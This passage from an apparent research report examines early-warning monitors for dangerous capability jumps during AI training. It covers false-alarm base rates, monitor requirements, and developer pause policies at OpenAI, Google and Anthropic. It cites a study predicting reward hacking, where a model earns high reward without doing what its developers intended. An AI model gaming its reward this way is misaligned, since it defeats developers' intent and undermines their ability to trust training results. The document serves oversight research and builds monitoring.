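This forecast is about a model that already exists and doesn't predict what the model will be able to do after more training. But measuring tiny probabilities could help predict that too, since on an ordinary test a model that succeeds once in a million attempts looks the same as one that never succeeds. If the success rate rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand between two checkpoints, an evaluator would have a warning without examining the weights.

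Abahana and colleagues (2026) come closer to monitoring a training run. They used training diagnostics to predict reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended. Their predictions had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means that, given one case with reward hacking and one without, the predictor would score the case with reward hacking as riskier 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

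A ROC-AUC of 0.82 is clearly better than chance but weak for an alarm. If the risk scores for harmless and harmful cases follow bell curves of the same width, an alarm that goes off in 5 per cent of harmless cases would catch only about 36 per cent of harmful ones, and an alarm that catches 90 per cent of harmful cases would also go off in about half of the harmless ones. Reward hacking is also a behaviour rather than a skill, so predicting it successfully is little evidence that the same approach would work for a new skill.

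Any internal signal should have to predict capability gains better than graded tests, fine-tuning and a simple trend line. The most convincing comparison would apply every method to the same checkpoints and record each prediction before the next test. An internal signal would be most valuable if it predicted a gain while graded tests and fine-tuning still showed no sign of one.

### What a usable internal monitor needs

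The experiments on grokking and language models suggest four requirements:

- **A target or a general signal.** A monitor can look for a known mechanism, as Chen and colleagues did with grammatical attention in BERT, or for a general sign of reorganisation, such as a change in the local learning coefficient. The first kind misses unfamiliar mechanisms, and the second can't tell a developer which ability is forming.
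- **Frequent checkpoints.** Induction heads formed so early and so quickly in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied that, with checkpoints as far apart as those of Du and colleagues, the whole change would have been over before the first one.
- **Enough lead time to act.** Researchers usually report lead times in training steps, but a developer needs to know how many days it has. OpenAI's first round of tests on Astra took a few days, so a warning that comes an hour before the ability appears would leave no time to run similar tests first.
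- **A tested error rate.** The monitor has to prove itself on runs where nothing happened as well as on those with a jump. The best alarm that Mehendale and Chopra found gave no false alarms, but with only five runs to test this on, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45 per cent.

None of the early-warning signals proposed so far meets all four requirements for a frontier model. Saving frequent checkpoints mostly takes money and storage. Testing a signal's error rate is harder, because developers train few frontier models and each differs from the last. They would probably have to estimate error rates on smaller models and hope that those rates also apply to frontier models.

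### How many alarms would be real?

Even a good monitor would produce mostly false alarms if dangerous jumps are rare. For example, a developer might check 100 checkpoints, only one of which is followed by a real jump. A monitor with a 90 per cent chance of flagging that checkpoint and a 5 per cent chance of flagging each of the other 99 would raise about five false alarms on average, and at most one correct alarm.

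The expected number of true alarms is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The expected number of false alarms is 99 × 0.05 = 4.95. Only 0.9 / (0.9 + 4.95), or about 15 per cent, of the alarms would be real. Changing the two error rates has very different effects:

| Chance of detecting the jump | False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4.95 | 15% |
| 100% | 5% | 4.95 | 17% |
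| 90% | 1% | 0.99 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 90% |

Perfect detection barely improves the result, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent triples it.

Showing that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent would require about 300 independent checkpoints where the monitor raised no alarm and no jump followed. Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, because a signal that has drifted too high at one is likely to be too high at the next. Three hundred checkpoints from one run might therefore provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

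Requiring two different signals to agree could help. If each had the error rates from the original example and their errors were unrelated, both would detect the real jump 81 per cent of the time, and both would give a false alarm only 0.25 per cent of the time. About 77 per cent of joint alarms would then be real. But two measures that both respond to general reorganisation would probably share many of the same errors, which would reduce the benefit.

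Even an alarm that is right only 15 per cent of the time is informative, because it raises the chance that a given checkpoint precedes a jump from 1 per cent to 15 per cent. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. How useful this is depends on what the developer does next.

### What an alarm could trigger

The most sensible first response to an alarm would be extra testing. The developer could save checkpoints more often, run its full set of dangerous-capability tests on the current checkpoint, and fine-tune a copy to see whether an ability is close to appearing. Training could continue during the tests. If each alarm led to a few days of testing, the five or so false alarms in the example would inconvenience the evaluation team but be manageable for a company training a frontier model.

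Existing policies leave room for this. Google can run its early-warning tests more often and bring in outside experts to judge how close a model is to a dangerous level. OpenAI can choose an extra checkpoint to test during development, and its framework requires additional safeguards for a model that the company forecasts will reach the Critical level. It also makes sense to protect the model's weights better against theft before anyone has confirmed the ability.

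Pausing training is much more expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened its security and monitoring, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. If every alarm in the example led to a two-week pause, the false alarms alone would stop training for about ten weeks. A developer would want a second piece of evidence before pausing, such as a sharp rise on a graded test.

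OpenAI uses a stricter rule for misconduct. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That rule suits a model that may already be breaking into something. Developers have more time to investigate a sign that an ability might appear later in training, provided the lead time is as long as they think.

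Whether a company would stop for a capability warning also depends on its competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Under the narrower commitment in the current version, Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.
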